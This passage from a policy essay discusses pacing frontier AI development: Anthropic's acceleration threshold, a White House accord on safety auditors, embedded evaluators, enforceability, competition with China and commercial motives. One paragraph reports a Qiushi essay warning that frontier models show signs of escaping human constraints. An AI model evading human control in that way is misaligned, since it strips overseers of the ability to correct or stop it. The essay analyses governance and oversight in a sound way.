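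Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for acceleration that is met if the company either observes the speedup or expects it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

Other people can check an observation, at least in principle, but waiting for one means getting the result late. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and the models that accelerate research are already in use by the time anyone can measure their effect.

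Acting on a forecast gives more warning but relies on the forecaster's judgment. A company can predict slow progress to avoid restrictions or fast progress to impress investors, and outsiders can't easily prove either forecast wrong in time. Anthropic made its announcement while preparing to sell shares, so it had some reason to sound optimistic about its technology, although false statements in a securities filing can be costly.

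Anthropic's policy sensibly allows either kind of evidence, because the right standard depends on what follows from crossing the threshold. A forecast seems good enough to justify admitting more evaluators or improving security, which would be useful even if the acceleration never came. A long halt would need stronger evidence, but a government can't insist on observing an irreversible danger first. In that case, it could base a halt on a forecast from people outside the company and have the halt end automatically unless new measurements support extending it.

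### What governments have agreed to

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The accord contained four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted in December:

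- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

None of this limits how fast the companies may improve their models. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every deadline while doubling its spending on capability research. The accord may still make pacing easier later, because auditors already working with the companies could check compliance with any future limit. Sam Altman has also suggested that discussing limits on perplexity could further the accord's aims, according to Mowshowitz.

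Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the president's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Two weeks earlier, Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He softened his tone in November, telling Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they didn't leave the US far behind China. But on November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He therefore seems unlikely to sign a binding limit on the pace of AI development soon. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force, and Lotz notes that calls for restrictions are growing as control of Congress changes.

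The White House is also working on a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei's November essay welcomes. A hotline wouldn't slow AI development either, but two governments that can't tell each other about an accident are unlikely to agree on limits to development.

### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who has long analysed the manifestos of technology executives, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but doesn't want AI companies to design their own regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company could abandon any part that got in its way. He thinks existing regulators could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

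Karpf is particularly sceptical of embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose large fines. Karpf expects voluntary evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who have the same skills but earn a fifth as much would eventually apply for those jobs, and might hesitate to criticise a future employer.

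Amodei partly answers this in the November essay by calling for laws that would require embedded evaluators and let the government block dangerous models, but the proposal doesn't solve the problem of pay. A government could charge AI companies a fee, use it to pay evaluators competitive salaries, and bar them from joining a company they had recently assessed. Such rules would shrink an already small pool of candidates, but without them Karpf's prediction seems likely to come true.

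### Whether anyone could enforce it

Another objection is that nobody has defined pacing in a way that a regulator could enforce. In September, Amodei described it as ensuring that companies take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, a standard that no court could apply. Pachocki's proposal didn't specify who would decide whether a company had crossed a limit.

The newer proposals include numbers, such as a 60-day wait or a 20% share, but still rely on terms that people could dispute. If the waiting period covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", a company could avoid it by releasing a series of small improvements, each too minor to count. The simplest rule, that companies must use all their computing power to serve customers, is much easier to enforce, and Lifland and colleagues think the US could impose it with very little preparation. So most of the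 rules that regulators could enforce today are blunt, and rules that respond to evidence need institutions that don't exist yet. That is a good argument for the July statement's request to build the tools first.

### Whether a rival would gain

Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 60–90 day wait might delay American companies by two to five months, which would erase a large part of that lead if China kept its pace. Amodei replies that the US has other ways to restrain China, such as tighter controls on chip exports.

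Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones to some extent, because Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American models and spies can steal only what American companies have invented. This is reasonable, but the argument weakens as Chinese developers rely more on their own research, and it doesn't help if the US slows for years.

Chinese institutions have begun to describe the danger in similar terms. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and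 set safety standards. Neither is an offer to slow down, but both are evidence against the Treasury Secretary's confident claim that China won't pause, which nobody can test without proposing a pause.

### Delayed benefits and commercial motives

Pacing would also delay any benefits of frontier AI. This matters personally to Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he argues that progress would still seem fast. By Bostrom's rule of thumb, at the actual death rate, a five-month delay would be worthwhile for people alive today if it cut a 20% risk of catastrophe to about 19.7%. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that companies would waste the time, can reasonably reject even a delay that short.

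The effect of a slowdown on current users depends on the method. Customers lose a lot if a company stops serving them to do safety research. In Dean and Larsen's example, pacing instead raises the share of computing power that serves customers from about a fifth to 51%, so people would get more use out of existing models while waiting longer for new ones.

Finally, AI companies may benefit from raising the alarm. Talk of dangerously powerful AI makes their products sound impressive, and a slowdown could help a company that is already ahead. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone selling shares.

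Some of the evidence doesn't fit a purely commercial explanation. Staff from companies trailing Anthropic signed the July statement too, and OpenAI gave its competitors useful information when it published its loss figures. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that obeying AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Neither is an obvious request from someone who wants a convenient law. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate".

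A company's motives affect which of its proposals deserve trust, but not whether its warnings are true. A limit that binds the company proposing it and that outsiders can check would be worth having even if the company's motives were entirely commercial.
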